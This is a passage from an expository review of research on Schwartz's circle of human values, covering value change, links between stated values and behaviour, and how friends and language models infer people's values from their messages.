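The pattern was also fairly weak. The two dimensions of the map captured between 33 and 36 per cent of the variation in the changes. They would have captured about 20 per cent even if the changes had been unrelated, and somewhat more in the smaller groups, where the analysis picks up chance patterns. Bardi and colleagues describe the increases in compatible values as slight.

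One reason for the weakness is that a difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either. If reliability is the same on both occasions, the share of the variation in the differences that reflects real change is

(reliability − retest correlation) / (1 − retest correlation).

For the school students, this gives 49 per cent if reliability is .81 and 27 per cent if it is .73. So even perfect knowledge of how their values really changed would explain at most about half of the changes in their scores.

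Temporary moods could also produce a circular pattern without any lasting change in values. A student who feels adventurous on the second occasion may rate stimulation and hedonism higher and security lower, then return to normal the next week. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring values on only two occasions cannot rule this out. They cite Finnish research in which young people's security values rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their previous level, although that research compared different groups of people.

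Scoring is another problem, because three of the four studies used centred scores, so a rise in one value had to be accompanied by a fall elsewhere. Bardi and colleagues reply that centring doesn't require the falls to be in opposing values. They also analysed changes in rank order, though ranks have the same limitation, and report that a preliminary analysis with uncentred scores gave promising results. Their reply is convincing for relative priorities, but a student whose achievement score rises and whose benevolence score falls may still care about other people as much as before.

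Each person in these studies also contributes only one change per value. The results show that people who came to value stimulation more tended to value security less than before. Researchers would have to measure Lena many times to find out whether one value falls when the other rises in her own life.

### Experiments that promote or prime a value

Experiments can test whether changing one value causes others to change. Earlier experiments had suggested that people connect opposing values in memory. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2006), in *Basic human values*, asked people to rate values in pairs. Participants rated the second value faster when it was compatible with or opposed to the first than when the two were unrelated.

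In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues then tried to change students' values. At Cardiff University, 175 students ranked 16 values, four from each higher-order group. Next, the researchers showed most of them an invented ranking with one group's four values at the top, and presented it as the average for Cardiff students. These students compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering description of people with such priorities, and explained in writing why students might hold them. A control group did a memory task instead.

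Everyone then ranked 16 different values, so nobody could copy the order they had seen. The table shows the average change in rank, with positive numbers for values that became more important. It excludes nine participants who had become suspicious.

| Values promoted | Change in self-transcendence | Change in self-enhancement | Change in openness | Change in conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
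| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In a ranking, some values have to fall when others rise. If the drop had been spread evenly across the other three groups of values, each would have fallen by 0.8 or 0.9 places. Instead, nearly all of the drop was in the opposing group, and changes in the unrelated groups did not differ significantly from those among control participants. The invented averages can't explain this, because opposing and unrelated values ranked about equally low in them. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that promoting one value can lower its opposites.

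It is less clear how deep the change went. The students did the second ranking straight after the manipulation, and some may have given answers that seemed to fit the kind of person they had just read about. Bardi and colleagues also point out that a laboratory experiment pushes a single kind of value, while a year of ordinary life may push several in conflicting directions.

Maio and colleagues also ran four priming experiments, which brought a value to mind without trying to change it. In one, students unscrambled sentences containing words about stimulation, tradition or furniture, then compared themselves with the average student. The stimulation words increased their tendency to rate themselves as better than average, and the tradition words reduced it. In two others, priming security made people cleaner and less curious, while priming self-direction did the opposite. In the last, people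 primed with achievement did better at puzzles and helped the experimenter less, while those primed with benevolence did worse and helped more.

These results fit the circle well, but researchers have disputed how reliably priming of this kind affects behaviour. Wheeler, DeMarree and Petty (2014) argue in *Understanding Prime-to-Behavior Effects* that such effects are real but depend on particular conditions. The priming experiments therefore support the circle less strongly than the ranking experiment, which measured values directly and found large differences.

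### Predicting later and more considered values

The retest correlations allow a simple forecast of a person's later values, which moves the old score part of the way towards the average. Suppose a student scores one standard deviation above average on tradition. With a retest correlation of .63, the best guess for nine months later is 0.63 standard deviations above average, and the student has about a 79 per cent chance of still being above average. With the Australians' correlation of .41 over two years, the chance is 67 per cent. An AI system meant to predict later values should have to beat this forecast.

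The circle could help a predictor that has newer information about some of a person's values. If someone now rates tradition much higher than a year ago, the predictor might lower its estimate of how much stimulation matters to them relative to their other values. The findings on value change support such an adjustment, but only a small one.

Predicting someone's more considered values is a different problem, because values can change without careful thought. Bardi and Goodwin's *Dual Route to value change* distinguishes automatic from effortful routes to changing one's values and names five triggers for change: priming, adapting to a new situation, identifying with a person or group, wanting to be consistent, and direct persuasion.

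The Cardiff students changed their rankings after reading false information about their peers. Their new rankings followed the circle closely, but there is no reason to think they were wiser than the old ones. By learning to predict such changes, an AI system could become good at predicting how people respond to social pressure.

A test that gives people missing facts and then questions them again should allow them several weeks to think. Some participants should answer again without getting the facts, so that researchers can separate the effect of the facts from changes that would have happened anyway. The AI system would have to predict who would change, and in which direction, before the second round.

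## Studies linking stated values to behaviour

Someone's answers to a questionnaire can predict their answers a month later well but their behaviour poorly. Studies mostly find weak correlations between people's values and single acts, and at best moderate correlations between values and long lists of similar acts.

To get a sense of what these correlations mean, imagine a predictor that knows two people's scores on a value and has to say which of them did something more often. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve,

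chance of being right = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / 180°

A correlation of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, .10 gives 53 per cent, .30 gives 60 per cent and .50 gives 67 per cent.

### Acts chosen to express a value

One common method is to pick acts that seem mainly to express one value, find out how often people do them, and correlate those frequencies with people's value scores. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, did this for the ten values in three studies, using behaviour ratings from participants, their partners and peers. Stimulation and tradition correlated strongly with the acts that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction correlated moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

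Benevolence, the value that people in most countries rank highest, is among the worst predictors of behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms are part of the reason. Most people look after a sick parent because others expect it, even if they don't rank benevolence very high, so the act reveals little about their priorities. Nobody expects anyone to take up skydiving, so people who do it probably want excitement.

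Ratings by partners and peers are a useful check on self-reported behaviour, because people who have just described themselves as adventurous may describe their behaviour to match. A partner has less reason to make the two agree, but sees only some of what a person does and may rely on a general impression.

A later study by Schwartz and others extended the method to the nineteen values, with 1,857 people in four countries and ratings from partners. It retested the explanation from norms, with mixed results. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), the study's main finding was that acts often result from a trade-off between values on one side of the circle, which encourage the act, and values on the opposite side, which discourage it.

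This method makes it more likely that studies will find a strong link between values and behaviour, since researchers choose the acts to fit the values. Some acts used in this research even include the motive. Skimina and colleagues list buying luxury clothes so that other people will notice, and avoiding arguments so that others won't be angry. Someone who reports doing these things often is reporting a value as well as a behaviour, which raises the correlation. An AI system that has to predict whether a man will buy an expensive coat has to do so without being told the motive.

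### Acts from ordinary life

Skimina and colleagues therefore started from a list of 209 everyday acts that nobody had chosen with values in mind, such as washing dishes, gambling and visiting a museum. In their first study, 703 Polish people aged 16 to 72 said how often they had done each one, from never in their lives to more than ten times in the past year. They completed the PVQ-RR about two weeks later, which made it harder to keep their answers consistent. The researchers centred the value scores and adjusted the correlations for age and sex.

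Most of the correlations were quite weak. Only two values correlated above .30 with any acts: tradition, mainly with religious practices, and self-direction of thought, mainly with reading. Four of the nineteen values had a clear pattern of related acts, six had a weak one, and nine had none that the researchers could discern. The caring form of benevolence correlated −.01 with giving to charity and .04 with volunteering for a club or organisation. The volunteering figure is close to the .06 correlation between benevolence and volunteering in the European Social Survey.

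However, the list covers some values poorly. It has few acts from work or study, where people mostly pursue achievement, and none that involve helping or quarrelling with friends and family. Benevolence in Schwartz's theory concerns people one knows, so a weak link with charity for strangers doesn't contradict the theory, but it is a reason to be cautious about predicting charitable giving from a high benevolence score.

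Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, measured behaviour with whole scales instead of single acts. Psychology students at Cardiff University reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving a stranger a lift, and 12 environmentally friendly ones, such as turning off unused lights. Among the 236 students with complete data, 212 of them women, the nineteen values together explained 14 per cent of the variance in helping and 23 per cent in environmental behaviour, adjusted for the number of values.

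Hanel and colleagues set out to compare seven models of values, but dropped four because their measures were unreliable or overlapped too much. Of the remaining three, Schwartz's did best. A rival questionnaire with 18 items explained 6 per cent of the variance in helping and 8 per cent in environmental behaviour. Schwartz's questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, is about three times as long, which may account for part of the difference.

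Nearly all of the success in predicting environmental behaviour came from one value, concern for nature. It correlated .48 with the behaviour and so explained 23 per cent of the variance on its own, about as much as all nineteen values together. Students had in effect reported whether they cared about the environment and then whether they acted like it, so the prediction depended little on the circle.

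The table converts some of these results. People reported their own behaviour in every row.

| Value | Behaviour | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance of saying correctly who did more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring) | Volunteering | .04 | 0.2% | 51% |
| Concern for nature | Changing a habit for the environment | .25 | 6% | 58% |
| Hedonism | Getting drunk | .26 | 7% | 58% |
| Self-direction of thought | Buying a book | .32 | 10% | 60% |
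| Tradition | Following a religious programme on radio or TV | .37 | 14% | 62% |
| All nineteen values | Scale of 20 helpful acts | .37 | 14% | 62% |
| Concern for nature | Scale of 12 environmental acts | .48 | 23% | 66% |

All of these except the volunteering result are among the strongest in the two studies. The chances are approximate because people answered on five-point scales, and many pairs would tie.

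### Attitudes and personality traits

Attitudes are judgements of particular things, such as a political party or a proposed law, so they are closer to decisions than values are. A 2013 meta-analysis by Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer combined the results of many earlier studies of values and social attitudes. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, they found that attitudes about care and fairness are linked to how much people's values focus on themselves rather than others, and that the links between values and attitudes depend on the context in which people live.

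A personality trait describes how someone usually thinks, feels and behaves, while a value is something the person wants or thinks important. Someone can value creativity, for example, without doing anything creative. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, by Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, combined 60 studies of Schwartz's ten values and the five traits that psychologists measure most often. The strongest link was between benevolence and agreeableness, the tendency to be cooperative and kind, with an average correlation of .45, or .61 after correcting for measurement error. Self-direction and openness to experience had a corrected correlation of .52, and none of the other 48 pairs exceeded .50. Emotional stability had no dependable link with any value.

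The observed correlation of .45 is the relevant one for predicting someone's score on a personality test. A correlation of that size explains 20 per cent of the variance in scores and gives a 65 per cent chance of correctly picking which of two people scores higher.

Benevolence correlates well with agreeableness but only marginally with benevolent acts, partly because people usually report their traits and values on similar questionnaires, and some PVQ items describe behaviour. One security item, for example, describes a woman who avoids anything that might endanger her. Parks-Leduc and colleagues expected such items to inflate the correlations between values and traits, and ten of the fifteen links they examined were stronger with the PVQ than with the older Schwartz Value Survey. The correlations also differ because a trait summarises behaviour over years, while a single act also depends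 on many other things.

### Why prediction weakens between a value and an act

A value usually affects behaviour through several steps, and each step weakens the connection. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which people read about situations with two possible courses of action. Their values predicted how attractive they found each option, but had no further effect on their choices once the researchers controlled for attractiveness. Suppose a value correlates .30 with an attitude and the attitude correlates .50 with an act. If the value affects the act only through the attitude, the value correlates .15 with the act (.30 × .50).

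The situation also has to make the value relevant. Skimina and colleagues compare values to traits such as aggressiveness. An aggressive man reacts more readily to provocation, but he is not aggressive all day. Similarly, someone who values benevolence highly is quicker to respond when a friend needs help, but may spend most of the week in situations where nobody does.

*The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* (Kesberg and Keller, 2018) cites research in which the situations themselves accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how people experienced them. Kesberg and Keller examined whether values help explain the rest by asking 238 Americans and Germans to reconstruct their day in detail. People who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and people who valued benevolence reported fewer, but there was no clear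 pattern overall.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people's general priorities carry over to particular situations. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed the PVQ-21, answered questions about concrete dilemmas, and ranked the values that had guided each answer. A language model translated those rankings into Schwartz's ten values. When a dilemma involved two values of unequal importance, the person's PVQ profile put them in the right order about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

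By the formula above, 53 per cent is equivalent to a correlation of only about .09. The true link may be stronger, since the PVQ-21 is a short and noisy questionnaire and the language model will have made some mistakes in translation. But some of the 53 per cent could come from priorities that nearly everyone shares, in which case knowledge of the individual would contribute even less.

How participants weighed values in the dilemmas also depended on the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but in questions about personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity, so a single ranking of a person's values cannot be right in both cases.

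Several values may also affect the same decision. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. Their answers were nearly identical, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which value had mattered.

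A value adds less to a prediction when an opposing value is already included, because people who score high on one tend to score low on the other, so the two scores partly repeat the same information. In Skimina and colleagues' data, getting drunk correlated .26 with hedonism and −.19 with the form of conformity that concerns rules. If the two values correlated −.30 with each other, for example, they would together explain about 8 per cent of the variance in getting drunk, compared with 7 per cent for hedonism alone.

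Some acts serve opposite values for different people. Skimina and colleagues call these acts value-ambivalent, a term from work by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and others. One donor gives to a hospital because strangers need treatment, and another gives to get their name on its wall. Giving may correlate positively with universalism in the first kind of donor and negatively in the second. In a mixed sample the two correlations cancel out, so the overall correlation can be zero even when people's motives are strong.

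Skimina and colleagues' second study could in principle detect such acts, because the week of phone prompts described earlier recorded what mattered to people at the time. After dropping some unusable answers and acts that people had not chosen freely, the researchers had 9,416 acts from 369 of the 374 participants. They selected the acts in which a value was unusually important and had two judges sort them into 88 kinds of activity. If different people reported opposing values during the same kind of activity, both values would show up for that activity.

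This study also found meaningful links between values and daily behaviour, but the values were those people reported at that moment. A predictor with only a PVQ profile would first have to work out which values a situation will make important.

### The same value in different acts

People also have to connect an act with a value before the value can motivate the act. Psychologists call an act that exemplifies a value an "instantiation" of that value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that beliefs make this connection. Someone who cares about nature will want an electric car if they believe it does less harm than a petrol car, and will avoid one if they believe it does more.

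An online experiment with 1,724 people tested the idea. In each of three trials, participants read about a choice. Some read a neutral description, some read that the act would promote a certain value, and others that it would hinder it. Participants then rated how the act related to the value, how they felt about the act and whether they intended to do it. In all three trials, beliefs about how the act related to the value strongly affected the link between people's values and their attitudes and intentions, and determined whether that link was positive or negative.

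The experiment measured intentions in described situations, and real behaviour may respond less. It does show that a predictor needs to know people's beliefs, which the PVQ leaves out. Suppose concern for nature correlates .30 with buying an electric car among people who think such cars are clean, and −.30 among people who think they are harmful. If 80 per cent hold the first belief and the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole population is .18. Value scores then explain about 3 per cent of the variance, but would explain 9 per cent if the predictor also knew each person's belief. The same problem arose when Fred chose the wrong box.

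Countries differ in their shared beliefs and in the acts that express a value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research by Paul Hanel and others, which found that saving water was a typical way to express environmental concern in Brazil but not in Britain, while the reverse was true of choosing greener transport. A predictor trained on data from Brazilians might therefore predict that environmentally minded Britons take shorter showers, but not that they cycle to work.

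In other cases the link itself changes. Where church and state were on good terms, religious people tended to value tradition and conformity, as the theory predicts. Where they were in conflict, religiosity was linked less strongly to these values and more strongly to universalism. The relationship between values and placing oneself on the political left or right reverses between post-communist countries and countries that were never communist. Tests of measurement invariance won't reveal these differences because they examine only the questionnaire.

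Links with broad personality traits seem to vary less. Parks-Leduc and colleagues tested whether 50 correlations between traits and values depended on how individualistic a country is, and found a significant effect for four of them. They found seven when they tested the strictness of a country's social norms. Chance alone would produce two or three in each set. Each test had fewer than 50 studies, so they could have missed modest differences. The contrast still makes sense, because being kind is a similar tendency in Brazil and Britain, while which acts people regard as kind or responsible depends on local circumstances.

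### Adding up many acts

People who think values influence behaviour can reply that single acts are the wrong test. Whether someone helps on a given evening depends on tiredness, the weather and who happens to call. Over a year, these accidents partly cancel out, so a total over many acts should show the influence of values more clearly.

Suppose a value correlates .15 with each of many similar acts, and the acts correlate .10 with one another. The correlation between the value and a total of n acts is then

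.15 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × .10)).

| Acts in the total | Correlation with the value | Variance explained | Chance of saying correctly who did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | 2% | 55% |
| 10 | .34 | 12% | 61% |
| 50 | .44 | 19% | 64% |
| Unlimited | .47 | 23% | 66% |

A value explains five times as much of the variance in ten acts combined as in a single act. Beyond 50, adding more acts hardly raises this share, because the total then mostly reflects a person's stable tendency to do such things, which the value only partly explains.

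Skimina and colleagues found a similar improvement. For each value, they added up the ten acts that correlated most strongly with it, reversing the scores for acts with negative correlations. After adjustment for age and sex, these totals correlated with the values at .25 to .45, and at .32 on average. Without the adjustment, the average was .37.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same people's answers to choose the ten acts and to calculate the totals. In a sample of 703, correlations between unrelated things typically differ from zero by about .04. Among 209 acts with no connection to a value or to one another, the ten largest correlations would average about .09, and the total of those ten acts would correlate about .28 with the value by chance. Many real acts overlap, which lowers that figure, but the totals with the weakest correlations are still doubtful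 evidence. Choosing the acts in one sample and calculating the totals in another would give a fair estimate.

Any gain from adding up acts applies only to the total. In the example, if Noor scores higher on benevolence than Tomas, she has a 64 per cent chance of doing more helpful acts than he does over 50 occasions. On any one occasion, the correlation between value and act is still .15, because the effects of that occasion's particular circumstances aren't averaged out.

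Knowing how strongly someone holds a value may not change the prediction for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a charity asks people to give up next Saturday, and 20 per cent agree. If agreeing correlates .15 with benevolence, someone one standard deviation above average in benevolence has about a 26 per cent chance of agreeing, and someone two standard deviations above has about a 32 per cent chance. The best guess for both is still "no", as it would be for someone whose values were unknown. The scores could help a charity decide whom to ask first from a list of thousands, because small differences in probability add up over many requests. They are far less useful to an AI system that must decide whether to accept the invitation on Noor's behalf.

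Adding up acts helps more when the predictor already knows about them and uses the total to predict the next one. With a record of 50 similar decisions by Noor, the same formula, with .10 in place of .15 at the front, gives a correlation of .29 between their total and her next decision. That is nearly twice the correlation for her value score, but it explains only about 8 per cent of the variance, and an unlimited record would explain 10 per cent. To do much better, a predictor would have to know about the Saturday itself, including what else Noor had planned and whether she thinks the charity does any good.

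## Judging a person's values from acquaintance or from their messages

A close friend of Noor's might know what she had planned for Saturday and what she thinks of the charity. Friends, partners and relatives have years of such information, so their judgements give some idea of how well anyone can know a person's values without seeing their questionnaire answers. More recently, researchers have asked language models to judge people's values from their messages.

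### Friends, partners and relatives

Dobewall (2013) explains in *Human values and subjective well-being* why values might be hard to judge from outside. The judge sees only acts, and people may do the same thing for different reasons, as the two hospital donors did.

People are nevertheless fairly good at judging the values of someone they know well. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) correlated people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them well. The median correlation was .47 for the four higher-order values, close to the .51 for the Big Five personality traits. After correction for measurement error, the correlation for values rose to .65. Dobewall and colleagues call this remarkable accuracy, which is a fair description of how well others judge the underlying values. For people's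 actual questionnaire scores, the uncorrected correlation of .47 means that others' ratings explain 22 per cent of the variance.

Agreement is lower for narrower values. *Value structure and priorities* (Skimina and Cieciuch, 2018) studied 422 Polish people, nearly all in pairs of friends, partners or relatives. Each person completed a 48-item version of the PVQ twice, once about themselves and once about the other person. Across the nineteen values, the correlation between the two descriptions of a person averaged .35. It was highest for hedonism (.53), tradition (.51) and wealth (.49), and lowest for face (.17). With a correlation of .35, a judge would correctly say which of two people rates a value higher about 61 per cent of the time.

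The judges weren't just attributing their own values to the person they judged. The two people in each pair had only slightly similar values, and the correlations hardly changed when Skimina and Cieciuch controlled for the judge's values.

Still, a correlation of .35 explains only 12 per cent of the variance. Among the Israeli students, using the circle to estimate one of a person's scores from the other nine explained about 17 per cent. The comparison is rough because the Polish study measured narrower values, but knowing someone for years may be less useful for predicting one of their scores than having the rest of their questionnaire.

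Strangers probably judge a person's values less accurately than people who know the person. Skimina and Cieciuch cite a meta-analysis of personality traits in which average agreement with self-ratings ranged across traits from .29 to .41 for informants in general and from .37 to .48 for family members. They also cite a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring, whose participants thought values were more visible than traits but judged traits more accurately. People may therefore overestimate how visible other people's values are.

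A friend's rating of someone's values may be right even when it differs from that person's questionnaire answers. The Polish judges rated power and achievement as more important to their partners than the partners themselves did, perhaps because people play down their wish for status. A system that has to predict questionnaire answers would need to reproduce that understatement, even if the friend's rating is closer to the truth.

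### From word counts to conversations with a chatbot

Early programs for finding values in text relied on word lists such as the Personal Values Dictionary, which Vladimir Ponizovskiy, Ryan Boyd and others published in 2020. Counting words shows which values a writer mentions, but someone who complains about family traditions may mention them as often as someone who loves them. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes how researchers moved from such lists to trained classifiers, and then to language models that receive definitions of the values and read whole passages.

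Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried this with casual conversation. Twenty people with an average age of 23 chatted for several weeks with a bot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to act like a human friend. Each person sent it an average of 159 messages, on topics like work, exams and video games.

Day's main instructions did not mention values. But a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned each session from the earlier chats, and under one version of its instructions, it had to consider the person's core motivations, fears and values. The chats may therefore have revealed more about the person than ordinary chats would.

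Participants also completed the PVQ-RR. Gemini then read each person's chats and answered all 57 items as that person. Its answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random answers on a six-point scale would match exactly about 17 per cent of the time and come within one point between a third and half of the time. Giving the most common answer to each question would do better than answering randomly, but Yun and colleagues don't report this baseline. They mainly wanted to find out how people react when an AI describes their values.

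They do report weighted kappa, which compares the agreement on each value with the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model and the participants used each answer. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and large misses count more than small ones. The average of the nineteen kappas is only .25. The table lists them next to the correlations from the Polish pairs. Because kappas and correlations are different measures, it is better to compare values within a column than across columns.

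| Value | Close acquaintance: correlation | Model: within one point | Model: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | .53 | 65% | .33 |
| Tradition | .51 | 54% | .15 |
| Power: resources | .49 | 49% | .11 |
| Security: personal | .41 | 59% | .31 |
| Conformity: rules | .41 | 57% | .12 |
| Universalism: concern | .39 | 57% | .35 |
| Achievement | .38 | 79% | .41 |
| Benevolence: caring | .38 | 76% | .33 |
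| Self-direction: thought | .37 | 75% | .01 |
| Universalism: nature | .36 | 70% | .26 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | .35 | 57% | .37 |
| Stimulation | .34 | 62% | .37 |
| Power: dominance | .34 | 56% | .23 |
| Self-direction: action | .31 | 73% | .32 |
| Humility | .27 | 59% | .48 |
| Universalism: tolerance | .23 | 76% | .19 |
| Security: societal | .21 | 54% | .08 |
| Benevolence: dependability | .20 | 79% | .24 |
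| Face | .17 | 51% | .07 |

The percentages can be misleading. For self-direction of thought, the model came within one point on three quarters of the answers, yet its kappa was .01. A likely explanation is that nearly everyone said forming their own opinions was important and the model predicted this for everyone, without detecting who cared more. For humility, the model came within one point less often but had the highest kappa.

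With so few people, the kappas for single values are very uncertain, and the average is more trustworthy. The paper describes 20 participants, but the percentages are all multiples of 1/63, which implies three answers from each of 21 people.

Close acquaintances judged tradition and wealth well, but the model judged them badly. A partner sees how someone spends money and whether they keep religious holidays, but these subjects might not come up in a chat. The model's answers to the three wealth items were also inconsistent with each other, with an alpha of −.12. Its median alpha across all the values was .78, slightly above the participants' own .72. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model answering three similar questions from the same chats can easily give consistent answers that are wrong.

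### Whether shared priorities explain the correlation of .58

Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about .58 between the model's answers and the participants' answers "at the value level". They don't say which of several possible methods they used to calculate it.

They may have averaged each value over all the participants and then correlated the two sets of nineteen averages. In that case the result is not evidence about individuals. Skimina and Cieciuch found a correlation of .95 between the average ranking in people's self-descriptions and the average ranking in their partners' descriptions, even though agreement about individuals averaged only .35.

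If the .58 instead comes from correlating the nineteen scores within each person, it is a profile correlation. Using the group average as the prediction for every person would produce a correlation of a little over .5 among the Israeli students, so most of the .58 could come from shared priorities. Pooling everyone's scores into one calculation would have the same problem.

Knowledge of the typical person can account for much of a profile correlation. *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, a study of self-doubt rather than values, found a profile correlation of .47 between people's self-ratings and their mothers' ratings of them. The correlation fell to .29 after the researchers removed the typical profile.

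The remaining possibility is that the .58 is an average of correlations, each calculated across people for one value. It would then be impressive, well above the .35 for close acquaintances. The low kappas make this unlikely but can't rule it out, because kappa also falls when a model rates everyone too high or too low. Unless we know how the .58 was calculated, it is not good evidence that the model distinguished between individuals.

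Two other parts of the study give better evidence on this. In the first, participants saw two charts of their values, one based on their own PVQ answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the twenty said the chart from their own answers represented them better. Some of those who chose the model's chart blamed the questionnaire or how they had answered it. One had misread some items, and another, who is Korean, thought Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

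In the second, participants read AI-written answers to five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each answer was like them on a scale from 1 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Basis of the AI's answer | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Three personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's PVQ scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
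| Random PVQ scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers from random scores are the most useful comparison, because a vague and agreeable answer can seem right to almost anyone. The chat-based answers scored more than a point higher, so they must have contained something specific to the person. Some of that was style, since participants judged wording as well as opinions. But the answers from PVQ scores did nearly as well without any chats to imitate, which suggests participants also recognised their values.

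### Different values for different listeners

People may express different values to listeners other than Day. Koo and colleagues examined this with 79 chat logs from 18 people, mostly students or recent students, who each supplied between three and seven logs. Each log covered one contact or group, such as a parent, a boss or a group of friends. The researchers split the logs into conversations at gaps of two hours. A language model, Gemma 3, rated how strongly the participant showed each of the ten values in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The ratings for each log, weighted by the strength of the evidence, gave a value profile for each relationship.

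To test whether the profiles differed, Koo and colleagues built them from 70 per cent of the conversations and matched conversations from the rest to the most similar profile. They found the right relationship 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent for guessing, but most of the matches were still wrong.

The matches might also reflect subject matter more than values. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where achievement was the topic. The researchers chose the test conversations at random, so some may have continued a subject from a conversation used to build the profile.

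Participants' own impressions partly agreed with the model. Before seeing any results, they rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement towards this person than that one", based on the largest differences the system had found. When neutral answers were excluded, participants agreed with the model about the direction of the difference 71.2 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement could come from common expectations, since most people would guess that a student shows more achievement to a supervisor than to a friend.

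The ratings also matched the structure of the circle. After the researchers removed differences in people's average ratings, the average correlation between two values across conversations fell steadily from .26 for neighbours to −.17 for opposites. So a conversation that showed a lot of stimulation tended to show more hedonism and less conformity.

The circle in the model's ratings is weak evidence about the participants, however, because the model's instructions described it as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and had it rate all ten values together. It could have produced the circle from general assumptions about which values belong together. Human judges can do the same. The Polish participants' ratings of each other also formed a circle in roughly the predicted order, but someone who assumes that adventurous people dislike rules would produce part of that pattern without having observed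 it in the people they rated.

People can hold the same values everywhere and still have reason to show different ones, so variation in expression doesn't refute Schwartz's view that values carry over across situations. One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. His chat from the project he led showed more power and less benevolence, which he attributed to having to direct people. Another participant thought that the values that stayed the same across her chats described her, and that the ones that varied described how she treated different people.

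If a system combines all of someone's messages into one profile, the profile depends on whom the person writes to most. Suppose Noor's messages score 4 on power when she writes to colleagues and 2 when she writes to her family. If 80 per cent of her messages are to colleagues, the average is 3.6, and if only 20 per cent are, it is 2.4. Her own answers to the PVQ could be the same in both cases.

Koo and colleagues don't treat any of the profiles as more authentic than the others, or as an estimate of the person's general values. The most useful profile depends on the task. The profile of how Noor writes to her boss would be the best one for drafting an email to her boss, but using it alone to predict her PVQ answers could give wrong results.

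### Values that never come up

Some values rarely appear in messages. In the chat logs, the model found enough evidence to rate self-direction, stimulation and conformity in more than 94 per cent of conversations, but universalism in only 21 per cent and tradition in 18 per cent. Messages also miss what people discuss elsewhere. One participant, for example, texted his friends but called his father about anything important.

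Treating a person's silence about a value as a low rating is a mistake. One man in the chatbot study rated the importance of having a secure and stable country as 5 out of 6. Gemini gave it a 2 and explained, in his voice, that it was "not really something I think about", though the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he began to doubt his own answer, so asking people whether an AI's description of them seems right is not a reliable way to check it.

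The instructions contributed to this error by requiring Gemini to score every item. Koo and colleagues let their model answer "no data". In early trials without that option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that people had not discussed.

Forcing an answer can also lead a model to rely on irrelevant details. Another participant in the chatbot study rated being wealthy a 5, but Gemini gave it a 2 and cited a cheap kebab he'd had for lunch.

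When there is no direct evidence about a value, a system can start from the population average, which would probably have been closer than 2 for the man who valued a secure country. It could then use the circle to improve the estimate. Messages seldom show how much a person values tradition, for example, but they often show how much the person values conformity, which is next to it, and stimulation and self-direction, which are on the other side of the circle. Neither study tested this use of the circle. The gain would probably be less than the 17 per cent of variance explained in the Israeli data, because ratings from messages are noisier than a person's own answers. Asking the person directly about religion or family customs would probably help more.

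## Experiments on whether language models reproduce the circle

A language model that had learned the circle might infer a person's unknown values from the known ones without being told to. For example, it would predict that a man who loves adventure also enjoys pleasure and cares less than most people about custom. Researchers have tested for this by giving a model a short description of an imaginary person and having it complete a whole values questionnaire as that person.

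### Naming one value

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. Each model completed it 300 times under each of five prompts at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). One prompt, the "value anchor", told the model to answer as someone who cares about a single thing, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different questionnaire, so the model could not simply match the wording.

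The researchers turned each set of answers into a map, aligned it with the map from the 53,472 people in the 49-group study, and added up the squared distances between matching points. A total of 0 would be a perfect match.

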